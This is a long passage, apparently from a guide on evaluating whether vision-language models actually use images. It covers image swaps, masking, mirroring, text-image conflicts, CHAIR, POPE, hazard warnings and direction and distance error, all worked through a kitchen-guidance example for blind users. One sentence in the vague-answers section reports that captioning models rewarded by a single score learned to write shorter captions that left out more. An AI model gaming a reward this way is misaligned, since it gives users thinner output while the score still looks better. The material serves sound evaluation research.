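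On questions about which object was in front or behind, the model did worse than chance when it was given the photo. Its answers depended on the image, but it read the depth order backwards. One possible cause is the height cue described in *Why Far Looks Up*, which misleads a model when the farther object is lower in the picture. A changed answer is therefore evidence that a model uses the image, but not that it reads the image correctly. Liao and colleagues found the same three patterns across the capable models they tested.

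Image swaps are hardest for models when the wrong image looks plausible. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image did not support an answer. The models then stopped inventing evidence from blank images but sometimes still invented it from wrong images of the right type, which a test using only blank images would have missed. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes this harder case by retrieving, for each question, a similar-looking image with a different correct answer.

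### Masking the object

The tester covers the kettle in the image and asks again. A grounded model should now report that no kettle is visible instead of giving its position, but it should still mention the stool. *Ill-Posed by Design* uses software to outline the named object and fills the shape with grey. That works for some questions, but a kettle-shaped patch at one o'clock reveals the kettle's direction. A larger rectangle or several patches along the counter would hide it better.

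Testing a long answer takes more than one mask. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes each phrase of a free-text answer, finds the region it seems to refer to, disrupts that region and asks the model the same question again. In the kitchen example, this could show that the model stops saying "a stool is in the way" when the stool is hidden, but still says "the hob is on" when the hob is hidden. The second result would show that the warning did not depend on seeing the hob itself, though the model may still have used the photo, for example by inferring a lit hob from a steaming pan nearby.

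A changed answer also needs a control, because the edit could have disturbed the model in some other way. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) erases an object, fills in the background, and subtracts the model's error rate on a control question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. On two models, placebo edits moved the answers about a tenth as far as erasing the object did. In the kitchen example, a suitable control is a patch of the same size over bare wall.

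### Moving and mirroring

When the tester mirrors the kitchen photo, the kettle's direction should change from one o'clock to eleven o'clock. The hob is straight ahead, so its direction should stay at twelve o'clock, and this test can't use questions about it to check whether the model's answers depend on the image.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, mirrored the photos for 383 left-right questions from CV-Bench, which swaps the correct answer. Two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, had nearly the same accuracy on the original photos (73.1% and 72.1%). But Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for both photos in only 48.6% of original-mirrored pairs, compared with 63.7% for InternVL3-2B. The difference comes largely from Qwen2.5-VL-3B's tendency to answer "left", which led it to give the same answer for both photos in 46.0% of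 pairs.

InternVL3-2B gave the same answer to both photos in only 19.8% of pairs. In another 16.5%, its answer changed with the image but was wrong both times. A newer small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 93.2% on the original photos and 89.8% on pairs.

If the answer stays the same after the kettle moves, the model may still have detected the new position. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) studied robot models that failed when the target object moved. Information about the target in the image did influence the arm, but a shortcut based on the instruction overrode it. The test shows that the output did not follow the object, but other methods are needed to find out why.

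### Contradicting the image in the text

A user might mistakenly write "the kettle is on the hob, how do I reach it?" when the photo shows it on the counter. A grounded model should point out the conflict and give the kettle's position in the photo. *Words or Vision* (2025) added misleading text to four visual tasks and found that ten VLMs tended to follow the text over the image, which it called "blind faith in text". In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the misleading text was a wrong count of the objects in the picture, and models stopped correcting it as the true count rose.

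Other results showed the opposite pattern. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) also asked models to report what a caption said when it contradicted the image. Several, including LLaVA-OneVision, tended to report what the image showed instead.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, reconcile these findings by varying how reliable each source is. They took 2,765 questions for which a passage and an image supported different answers, blurred the images by six amounts and replaced six different shares of the words in the passages. Four open models shifted smoothly towards whichever source was in better condition. Barua and colleagues describe the model's preference as

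s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

where s is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer. The prior π₀ is the preference when the model has neither source. The terms e_T and e_V are the amounts by which the text alone and the image alone move the log-odds, and the weights β_T and β_V express any bias towards one source.

Suppose the user's message about the hob gives e_T = 3, a dim photo gives e_V = −1.5, the prior is zero, and the weights are 0.8 for text and 1.2 for the image. Then s = 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6, and the model assigns the text's answer a probability of about 65%, even though it gives more weight to visual evidence. Following the text in a conflict test therefore does not prove a general bias towards text.

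Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted new cases where both were. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. A rule that simply follows the more confident source explained 45–61%. A conflict test should therefore include both clear and poor photos, because the rate at which a model follows the text depends heavily on the quality of both sources.

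### Familiar things with unusual details

The language prior can also contradict the image without any misleading text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked neutral counting questions about altered images of well-known things. They added a third leg to birds, a fifth leg to mammals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed flags, chessboards, other game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

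Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unmodified images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the usual ones the researchers had predicted. Accuracy was 2.12% on animals with an extra leg. GPT-5 and Grok 4 behaved similarly. The perfect scores on unmodified images are not evidence that the models counted, because a model that recognises a puma can answer "four legs" from memory.

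Some of the alterations are also hard for people, who scored from about 45% to 96% under a time limit. But poor perception does not explain most of the models' errors. When Vo and colleagues removed the background or made it very different, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of usual answers fell to 35.12%. The original background had apparently led the models to answer from memory.

*COOCO* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) directly studied how the setting affects the way models name objects. Its dataset has 18,395 images based on photos of everyday scenes. In most of them, image-generation software has replaced one object with another that fits the scene well, moderately or badly, such as a large piece of ham in place of an office laptop. The researchers gave models from five families the object's coordinates and asked them to name it.

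Accuracy was about 0.8 on the original photos, 0.5 for new objects that fitted the scene well, and 0.4 for those that fitted moderately or badly. As a control, Merlo and colleagues replaced some objects with new ones of the same kind, and accuracy stayed at about 0.8, so editing alone does not explain the drop. Poor fit doesn't explain most of it either, because accuracy fell by 0.3 even for objects that fitted the scene well. The replacements may have been harder to name.

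Adding visual noise gave clearer evidence. When moderate noise covered the object, accuracy fell to about 0.5 on the original photos and almost to zero for every kind of replacement that differed from the original object. The models were evidently using the rest of the scene to guess the hidden object. This helps them recognize a kettle in shadow on a counter, but it misleads them if the kettle has been replaced with a vase.

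Unusual scenes also make blind baselines more informative. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced all its images with noise. Models still averaged about 95% on questions about ordinary scenes but did much worse on those about scenes that defy common sense.

### Finding the altered view

A grounded model should be able to tell a change in viewpoint from a change in the scene. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 sets of four rendered views of virtual rooms. Three views in each set show the same room, and the fourth shows it after an edit, such as moving, rotating or deleting an object. The model must pick the edited view and explain the contradiction. Some unchanged views act as distractors, for example because the object is out of frame.

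| Edit | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| Detail changed | 97.0% | 83.2% |
| Room mirrored | 95.0% | 64.4% |
| Object deleted | 98.0% | 61.4% |
| Object moved | 71.6% | 27.2% |
| Object rotated | 76.0% | 7.2% |
| All | 83.3% | 39.7% |

GPT-6 Astra Pro was the best of six models, and the other five scored between 14.3% and 24.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, but distractors can push a model's score below that by leading it to choose the wrong view. In a development study, replacing the distractor with a clear frontal view raised Astra Pro's score to 100% on swapped and deleted objects and from under 30% to over 60% on moved ones. The low scores therefore don't show that the model ignores images. It detects many changes when they are easy to compare, but has difficulty distinguishing a changed room from a changed viewpoint.

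Cao and colleagues also had people check the explanation behind every correct choice. Across the six models, 404 of 1,368 correct choices (29.5%) lacked sufficient valid evidence. The rate was 12% for Astra Pro (48 of 397) and 37% for the other five models together. When only well-supported choices count, Astra Pro's score falls from 39.7% to 34.9%. A faulty explanation doesn't prove that the choice was a guess, because the checkers graded what the model wrote, not how it reached its answer. But a user who has to act on the explanation would still be misled.

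### Are the altered images too unnatural?

Models rarely see grey rectangles, scrambled patches or photos with a hole in them during training, so a changed answer may reflect confusion at a strange input rather than how the model treats ordinary photos. This concern partly applies to upside-down images. On CV-Bench's questions about above and below, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.5% on the original photos, but Cui and colleagues found that it was right about both the photo and its upside-down copy in only 64.8% of cases. Part of that drop may come from a language prior. The model may also have answered based on the real room, where a lamp still hangs above a table even if the photo is upside down.

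The objection is weaker for blank images because Liao and colleagues got the same results with real photos that belonged to other questions. Natural pairs, which are two ordinary photos for which the same question has opposite answers, avoid the problem. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) combines two photos with two yes/no questions so that the answer to each question is "yes" for only one photo. A model that always answers "yes" gets two of the four answers right, but never all four.

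Some natural pairs are also controlled variants. What's Up contains 412 photos of object pairs, and *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) notes that only one object moves between matched shots, so size, background and viewpoint stay fixed. *Lost in Space?* (2026) found that GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models were nearly perfect on simple questions of this type. Natural pairs therefore do not support the claim that current models ignore images in general, and testers need harder scenes than two objects on a table to find where the models still fail.

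Natural pairs can't replace every altered image. Users sometimes send a blank picture by accident, and a blank image is the realistic test for those cases.

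## Scoring invented and omitted objects

An answer that depends on the photo can still mention a toaster that isn't there or omit a visible stool. To count these errors, the tester splits each answer into small claims and matches the objects in them to the answer key. The tester then counts how many of the mentioned objects are in the photo and how many of the required objects the answer mentions.

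### Splitting guidance into claims

A claim should be small enough to be simply true or false. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) has a language model split image captions this way, so that "He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three claims. *BalCapRL* (2026) calls for the shortest possible factual claims and checks whether a person could point to what each claim describes in the image and whether the claim is true.

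Guidance is harder to split than a caption because much of it consists of instructions, which are neither true nor false. "Find the toaster with your hand" doesn't state that there is a toaster, but the user can't follow it unless there is one. The tester should therefore write down what each step takes for granted. For the kitchen answer with the invented toaster, the result is:

| Sentence | Claims |
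|---|---|
| "The kettle is on the far counter at your one o'clock, beside the toaster." | There is a kettle, a counter and a toaster. The kettle is on the counter, at one o'clock, beside the toaster. |
| "Take two steps right to avoid the stool, then four forward." | There is a stool. It blocks the direct path. The floor along the new path is clear. |
| "Find the toaster with your hand and the kettle is next to it." | There is a toaster within reach. The kettle is next to it. |
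| "Careful, the hob is on." | There is a hob. It is on. |

Users act on the assumptions in instructions, including false ones. In *Lost in Instructions*, AI-written instructions for blind participants included a step that used an AM/PM slider the product didn't have, and participants searched for parts and controls that did not exist. Other steps involved listening for a click that never came. A photo can't show whether a product makes a sound, so the answer key for such a task needs notes from someone who has handled the product.

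### Matching names to the answer key

The answer may contain "stove" where the key has "hob", so the key needs a list of accepted names. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, worked out the basic rules for captions. Their program makes every word singular and uses a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" to "person". It also treats "hot dog" as one term, so it does not count a dog.

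Broad words such as "table" were harder to score. The MSCOCO labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, so a caption that correctly mentioned a table could seem to invent one. The scoring method therefore accepted an object if it appeared in either the labels or the human-written captions for the photo. Using only one of these sources made the measured rate of invention higher and less accurate.

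Guidance needs a few more rules:

- **Plurals.** If the answer says "stools" and there is one, the tester can credit the stool and record the wrong number separately.
- **Parts.** A kettle's handle can count as part of the kettle, unless the task depends on it. If the handle has broken off, the key should say so, because *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that models consistently report a removed part as still present.
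- **Vague words.** "There is an obstacle at your one o'clock" helps the user avoid the stool, but "watch out for obstacles" fits any kitchen. The tester can credit a vague word only when the answer also says where the thing is.
- **Denials.** "I can't see a toaster" contains the word "toaster" but doesn't claim that there is one.

The tester should settle these rules before looking at any scores, whether a person, a program or a model judge will do the matching.

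### Precision and recall

Precision and recall are the two basic counts:

object precision = mentioned objects that exist / all mentioned objects

object recall = required objects mentioned / all required objects

The kitchen's required objects are the kettle, the stool and the hob. The counter is in the scene, but an answer doesn't have to mention it. The five kitchen answers score as follows, with each object counted once.

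| Answer | Objects mentioned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kettle, counter, stool, hob | 4/4 | 3/3 |
| Invented object | Kettle, counter, stool, hob, toaster | 4/5 | 3/3 |
| Misplaced object | Kettle, counter, stool, hob | 4/4 | 3/3 |
| Omitted object | Kettle, counter | 2/2 | 1/3 |
| Image-independent | Counter | 1/1 | 0/3 |

The image-independent answer begins "Kettles are usually on the counter", which is a claim about kettles in general. Only the phrase "keep one hand on the counter" implies that this particular kitchen contains an object, the counter. The misplaced-object answer gets perfect scores even though following it would lead the user towards the lit hob, so directions need a separate score.

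Research on captions often uses a different denominator for recall. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) divides by all the objects in the answer key, so its measure would penalise kitchen guidance for not mentioning the curtains.

### CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues called their measure CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions:

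CHAIRi = invented object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

CHAIRi is one minus precision, but counting repeated mentions can change the result. The answer with the toaster mentions objects seven times, and two of those mentions are of the invented toaster, so its score is 29%. Counting each object once gives 20%.

The researchers wanted a new measure because existing ones rewarded similarity to captions written by people. One caption described a woman talking on a phone while sitting on a bench that wasn't in the image. It scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard similarity measure, while a caption without the bench scored 0.54. When the researchers trained one model to maximise CIDEr, its score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

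CHAIR does not count omitted objects, since captions are summaries and need not mention everything. This is its main weakness for guidance. The original version also checks only MSCOCO's 80 object categories, which include toasters but not kettles.

Caption length also affects the results. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same photos. The average length of LLaVA's captions rose from 64 to 91 words, and the share with an invented object rose from 33% to 63%. InstructBLIP stayed below 4% with both prompts, but its captions averaged only about eight words.

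Part of the increase comes from caption length, because each additional mention is another chance to invent an object. If each mention has an independent probability p of being an invention, a caption with n mentions contains at least one invention with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, that is 23% with five mentions and 64% with twenty. But LLaVA's rate per mention also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, so length was not the only cause.

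The same calculation applies to omissions. If a model mentions each required object 90% of the time and every scene has three, 27% of its answers will leave out at least one. A tester should therefore report the share of answers with an omission as well as recall.

### POPE

To keep the wording and length of captions from affecting the score, Li and colleagues replaced captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They called this method Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, or POPE. Half the questions are about objects in the photo and half are about absent ones. The researchers chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the photo. For a photo of a kitchen without a toaster, the third way might lead to a question about a toaster.

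The equal split revealed models that answered "yes" to almost everything. With randomly chosen absent objects, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 96% of questions. It recognised 99.5% of the objects that were present, but its accuracy was only 53.3%. POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). mPLUG-Owl's F1 was 68.1%, only slightly above the 66.7% that a model would score by always answering "yes".

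POPE can no longer distinguish good models well. With corrected labels, Neuhaus and Hein found that many models were right more than 90% of the time on both present and absent objects. Label errors also account for many of the remaining apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that sometimes answers after a single look at the image. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of those answers were wrong, but under the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 are right and another 41 are excluded as ambiguous.

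A more basic problem with using POPE to evaluate guidance is that its questions about specific objects don't test which objects a model will mention when giving directions. A model that says "yes" when asked whether there is a stool may still leave the stool out when asked for the way to the kettle. It may also invent objects that the tester didn't ask about.

Researchers still use both CHAIR and POPE in 2026. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports CHAIR with a fixed prompt and a 512-token limit, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE. Both measures remain useful for comparing results with older ones, but neither provides enough guidance.

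### Newer methods that check claims

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts inventions and omissions separately in long captions. For 160 images, a model judge compares each caption with one written by a person, lists the differences and checks them against the image. An extra detail counts as an invention only if the image contradicts it, so a real toaster that the human writer left out doesn't count as one.

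The judge found more errors when it had a human caption for comparison. Without one, it found 0.44 omissions per caption instead of 0.80, and 0.97 inventions instead of 1.52, although the captions under test came from the same model. A low omission count from a judge without a human caption may therefore mean that the judge missed the omitted objects too.

*OmniCapBench* (2026) distinguishes facts that an answer omits from facts that it contradicts, and treats contradiction as worse. In the kitchen, saying "the way ahead is clear" is worse than not mentioning the stool, because it could lead the user to stop feeling for obstacles.

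*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a model judge that receives one object from the answer key and decides whether a caption mentions it. A "no" means that the caption omitted the object, so this recall check can't detect invented objects. Using it to measure invention would favour wordy models, which mention more objects simply because they write more.

*VIABLE* (2026) covers answers to blind users' questions. Its list of failures has separate entries for nonexistent objects, visible evidence that the answer leaves out, and missing safety warnings. But its judge may name at most two failures per answer. If an answer leaves out a stool and a hob and invents a toaster, one of those errors can go unrecorded, so the format is better for diagnosing failures than for counting them.

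### Inventions in conversation

In *WanderGuide*, Kuribayashi, Uehara and colleagues (2025) studied a suitcase-shaped robot that leads blind people around a building and uses a VLM to describe what its camera sees. Five blind participants explored two floors of a science museum. The researchers then compared the robot's descriptions and answers to questions with the saved images.

| Error | 164 scene descriptions | 53 answers |
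|---|---|---|
| Misread text | 31 | 9 |
| Mistook an object for a similar one | 6 | 6 |
| Nonexistent objects or text | 11 | 15 |
| Misunderstood the user | Not applicable | 5 |
| User asked about something absent | Not applicable | 1 |
| No error | 117 | 21 |

Nonexistent objects and text accounted for 15 of the 53 answers in conversation (28.3%) and 11 of 164 in scene descriptions (6.7%), so they were about four times as common in conversation. The paper mistakenly calls both figures shares of errors. It also gives the second as 0.07%, which would make the difference about 400 times. That figure appears to be the fraction 0.067, rounded, with a percent sign added by mistake.

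Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that users' questions led the model to make more mistakes because they called for more detail. The error counts are incomplete because several nonexistent objects in one output count as a single error, and there is no category for omissions, so a description marked "no error" could have left out a staircase.

A question can also presuppose an object that isn't in the image. If a user asks "Where is the toaster?" about a photo without one, a model may answer with a location instead of correcting the user. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which the photo shows a folded newspaper and the question mentions a magazine. The model treats the newspaper as the magazine and bases its later reasoning on that mistake. In another example, the model notes that it can't see a licence plate but then picks a substitute and reports its position.

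Only one of the 53 answers in *WanderGuide* fell into this category, so false assumptions by users do not explain the high rate of invention there. They may matter more elsewhere. *VIABench* (2026), which collects videos from blind people, reports that their questions often don't match the scene because they can't see it. In one case the user was on a fixed staircase, and open models described a fault in a nonexistent escalator, while closed models recognised the staircase.

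*From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) describes tests for this problem. Some ask about absent objects and require the model to acknowledge that the evidence is missing. Harder versions delete an object from the photo but keep the surroundings that make it seem likely.

If a user asks about a toaster in a kitchen photo that doesn't show one, the right answer is that no toaster is visible in the photo. If the model gives the toaster a location, the tester should count it as an invented object, even though the user mentioned it first. The answer "There is no toaster in the kitchen" is also unsupported, because a toaster could be outside the frame.

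### Omitted hazards

Leaving out the stool is at least as serious as inventing a toaster, because the user may fall over a stool they weren't told about, whereas they may only feel along the counter for a toaster that isn't there. Yet a tester who reads only the answer will notice the invented toaster more easily than the missing stool.

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpers Become Hazards*, tested whether models point out dangers that the user hasn't mentioned. Their benchmark, SaLAD, has 2,013 everyday requests with real photos. In 1,070 of them the photo reveals a danger. One user asks whether a potted plant improves the look of a room, but the plant is on an air conditioner whose vibrations could make it fall. Another asks for directions where the road is flooded. The other 943 requests are harmless, and a model fails these if it refuses to help or warns too much.

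To pass a dangerous case, an answer must identify the risk and explain it. Refusing is not enough, and neither is a warning about something else. Across 18 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, the average was 30.65%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 57.2%. People also sorted some models' answers by hand:

| Answer to a dangerous request | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B |
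|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 39.8% | 39.2% | 64.8% |
| Refusal without useful information | 0.6% | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| Vague or irrelevant warning | 1.4% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| Specific warning | 58.2% | 49.6% | 27.5% |

Most failures were complete omissions, but some successful warnings didn't depend on the photo. On a smaller set, removing the image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success on dangerous requests only from 33% to 23.5%. One user with insomnia asks about taking three pills at once, which gives the model reason to warn them even if it can't see the packet. Hazard scores therefore need the same image-free control as other scores.

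Lou and colleagues also found that models correctly judged more than 80% of written safety rules. They conclude that the models have most of the knowledge but fail to apply it to images. But every rule in that test was true, so a model that tends to agree would have had an advantage.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared recognising a hazard with acting on it. The study used simulated kitchens with six kinds of hazard, such as a lit burner, metal in a microwave or a phone in a sink. In the first test, the model had to say whether the scene contained a hazard and identify it. In the second, the model had to choose the next action while doing a household task. It passed only if it chose the action that removed the hazard and said that removing the hazard was the purpose.

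| Model and input | Recognised the hazard | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image only | 52.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image and written description | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, image only | 35.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, image and written description | 57.2% | 19.7% |

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 100 examples because of the cost. The action test is also stricter, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. But in the 162 responses they read from various models, the most common failure was ignoring a hazard during the task after identifying it in the first test. Giving Qwen3-VL-32B its own hazard report before it acted raised its success rate from 19.7% to 32.5%. For guidance, a model's correct answer to "Is the hob on?" therefore doesn't show that its directions will mention the hob.

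A model can also get a high recognition score by reporting hazards whether or not they are present. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a hazard in 94.2% of hazard-free scenes when given only the image, and in 87.1% when also given the description. These figures aren't directly comparable with the recognition scores, which require the right hazard, but they show why a test needs safe scenes. In the kitchen, the tester can turn off the hob, take another photo and check that the model no longer gives the warning.

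### Vague answers

A model can avoid inventing objects by saying very little. The kitchen answer that doesn't depend on the image has perfect precision and zero recall, so a tester who counted only invented objects would rank it above the answer that mentions the stool, the hob and a nonexistent toaster.

*ClaimDiff-RL* found the same trade-off by training a captioning model with three different penalties for severe errors and counting the mistakes in the resulting captions.

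| Extra penalty for severe errors | Inventions per caption | Omissions per caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| Strong | 1.32 | 0.92 |

From the first setting to the last, inventions fell by 39% while omissions rose by 88%. Rewarding captions with a single overall score also reduced inventions, but those models quickly learned to write shorter captions that left out more. *Two Causes, Not One* found that omissions can also fall while inventions rise. Reporting only one of the two counts can therefore make either change look like a pure improvement.

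Hedging is another way to avoid a clear error. "There might be a stool or a chair somewhere ahead" is hard to mark wrong, but it doesn't help the user decide which way to step. *ClaimDiff-RL* treats hedging as an error when the image supports a definite claim, and reduces the reward further if a caption hedges too often. But if the photo is too dark to show whether the hob is on, the guidance should make that clear. *VIABLE* counts a definite answer about a blurry or ambiguous image as a failure.

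Full recall can also be misleading. An answer that lists everything in the kitchen, including the stool and the hob, and invents nothing has perfect recall and precision. But a blind user has to listen to the whole list and may already be walking when the stool is mentioned. The tester should record the answer's length and whether each warning comes before the step it applies to.

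## Scoring where the answer puts things

Precision and recall miss the error in the answer that puts the kettle at eleven o'clock, so the tester has to score positions separately. Answers can state a position in several forms, and each needs its own measure.

| Claim | Example | Measure | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | "The kettle is to the right of the hob" | Accuracy, compared with chance | Guidance and robots |
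| Direction | "At your one o'clock" | Angular error in degrees | Guidance |
| Distance | "About four steps away" | Error as a share of the true distance | Guidance, and robots that move around |
| Point | A pixel on the kettle's handle | Whether it is inside the object's outline | Robots that grasp things |
| Box | A rectangle around the kettle | Overlap divided by union | Robots, and checks of what a model has located |

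Some answers give no usable position. "The kettle is on the counter" states no direction, so its angular error can't be measured. The tester should report both the average error and the share of answers that give a usable position. Otherwise a model that gives directions only in easy scenes will look better than one that always gives them.

### Relations

A relation is either right or wrong, but what an accuracy of 58% means depends on the score for guessing. One correction is

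(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 58% becomes 0.44 when chance is 25%, but only 0.16 when chance is 50%.

Accuracy also depends on how the tester asks. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) introduces TableTest, a set of 4,032 rendered images that show every pair of 64 objects side by side on a table, in both orders. The researchers first checked that three open models could name at least 96% of the objects when each appeared alone, then asked the models eight kinds of question about which object was on the left and which on the right. As a control, they replaced each image with two sentences that stated where the objects were. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2.

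| Question | With the image | With a written description |
|---|---|---|
| Is A to the left or to the right of B? | 98% | 98% |
| The same, with "inside of" as a third option | 97% | 87% |
| Which object is on the left (or right) side of the table? | 88% | 98% |
| Is this statement true or false? | 86% | 99% |
| Which of these four statements is correct? | 86% | 93% |
| A is to the ___ of B | 74% | 93% |
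| Which of these four statements is wrong? | 44% | 85% |
| The ___ is to the left (or right) of the ___ | 26% | 96% |

A tester who used only one of these questions could have reported anything from 26% to 98%. The last question is the hardest to answer correctly, because the model has to name both objects in the right order. But this difficulty can't explain the whole drop, since Llama completed 96% of the same sentences correctly from a written description. In the questions with four statements, two were always correct, so chance was 50%, not 25%.

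Even swapping two words in a question could change the models' accuracy. When A was on the left, the three models averaged 89% on "Is A to the left of, or to the right of B?" and 66% when the question mentioned "right" first. They also judged 88% of true statements correctly but only 66% of false ones. A tester should ask about each relation in several ways, swap the objects' names, and include false statements.

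TableTest's scores are now out of date, as are those Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) reported in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*. They found that a model close to human level on general questions about images scored only 56% on basic spatial relations. The best models now get almost all of these right in simple photos. The effect of wording still matters when a model gives guidance and has to produce the whole sentence itself. In *SpatiaLab*, both people and models did worse without answer options.

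### Directions

Suppose the kitchen photo is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 70 degrees from its left edge to its right edge. The centre of the kettle is at pixel 3,000. To convert pixels to degrees, the tester first needs the focal length in pixels:

f = (4,000 / 2) / tan(70° / 2) = 2,000 / 0.700 ≈ 2,856

The kettle is 1,000 pixels to the right of the centre of the photo, so its direction is

arctan(1,000 / 2,856) ≈ 19.3° to the right

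The nearest hour is one o'clock, at 30 degrees, which is still off by 10.7 degrees. Even the best clock direction can be off by up to 15 degrees, so a tester shouldn't count that as a model failure.

Eleven o'clock is 30 degrees to the left and the kettle is 19.3 degrees to the right, so the error is 49.3 degrees. If the kettle is three metres away, a person who walked three metres towards eleven o'clock would end up about 2.5 metres from it. On a full circle, eleven o'clock is 330 degrees and the difference is 310.7 degrees. The error is the shorter way round, 360 − 310.7 = 49.3 degrees.

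The calculation assumes an uncropped photo from a lens with little distortion, and it gives the direction relative to the camera. The answer key, based on tape measurements, places the kettle 23 degrees to the user's right. A user who held the phone turned four degrees to the right would get the photo described here. The correct answer is one o'clock whether the angle is taken from the camera or the user.

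A mirrored frame of reference can produce the eleven o'clock answer. The cooker faces the user, so if the model uses the cooker's left and right, it places the kettle 19.3 degrees to the left instead of the right. The nearest hour is then eleven o'clock. Mirroring accounts for 38.6 degrees of the error, and rounding to the hour accounts for the other 10.7.

One such answer doesn't reveal the cause, because the model may also have misjudged the position or have a habit of answering "left". The tester can learn more by placing the kettle at ten, eleven, one and two o'clock in different photos. A model that reverses left and right will answer two, one, eleven and ten. A model that favours "left" will be right about the first two and wrong about the others. A model that sees poorly will make less regular errors. The tester can also score every answer against both the real key and a mirrored copy.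 If the errors are much smaller against the mirrored copy, the model is reversing left and right.

An average can hide such reversals. A model that is always 10 degrees off has the same average error as one that is 5 degrees off in 90% of scenes and 55 degrees off in the rest. The second model will sometimes send the user towards the hob, so a tester should also report how often the error exceeds a limit such as 45 degrees.

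Many benchmarks use broader categories. *SpaceCast-Bench* divides horizontal directions into eight sectors of 45 degrees and spaces the answer options 90 degrees apart. This works for testing whether a model understands a layout, but it can't distinguish a model that is 5 degrees off from one that is 20 degrees off.

### Distances

For distances, the usual measure is relative error:

|stated distance − true distance| / true distance

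The kettle is 3.05 metres from the user's feet in a straight line. If a step is 0.7 metres, as in *GuideDog*, "four steps" means 2.8 metres, an error of 8%, and "six steps" means 4.2 metres, an error of 38%. Dividing the error by the true distance makes sense for guidance because being half a metre out matters more for a stool 1.5 metres away than for a door ten metres away.

Relative error treats high and low estimates differently. Doubling the true distance gives an error of 100%, halving it gives 50%, and no underestimate can have an error above 100%. A model that usually underestimates could therefore score better than one that usually overestimates by the same factor. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the stated and true distances avoids this, because half and double then count equally. For obstacles, the tester should also report overestimates separately, because a user who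 hears that a stool is four steps away when it is two may walk into it.

Broad categories can be misleading here too. The distance questions in *SpaceCast-Bench* have four ranges, divided at 1, 2 and 3.3 metres. Under these ranges, an estimate of 2.1 metres for the kettle would count as correct despite an error of 31%, while an estimate of 3.4 metres would count as wrong with an error of 11%.

### Points and boxes

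A robot arm needs to know where in the image to reach. If the model gives a point, the tester checks whether the point lies inside the object's outline. If the task is to pick up a kettle, the tester should use the outline of the handle, because the hot body is a poor place to grip.

The standard measure for boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the model's box and the correct box share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box around the kettle is 300 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but 100 pixels too far right. The shared area is 200 × 300 = 60,000 pixels. The total area is 90,000 + 90,000 − 60,000 = 120,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.5. Many tests require an IoU above 0.5, so this box would fail them.

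In the kitchen photo, that shift is less than 2 degrees, which would make no difference to someone following spoken directions. At the kettle's depth, it is about 10 centimetres, enough for a robot's gripper to miss the handle. Box scores are therefore too strict for judging spoken directions but can be too lenient for judging a robot's reach.

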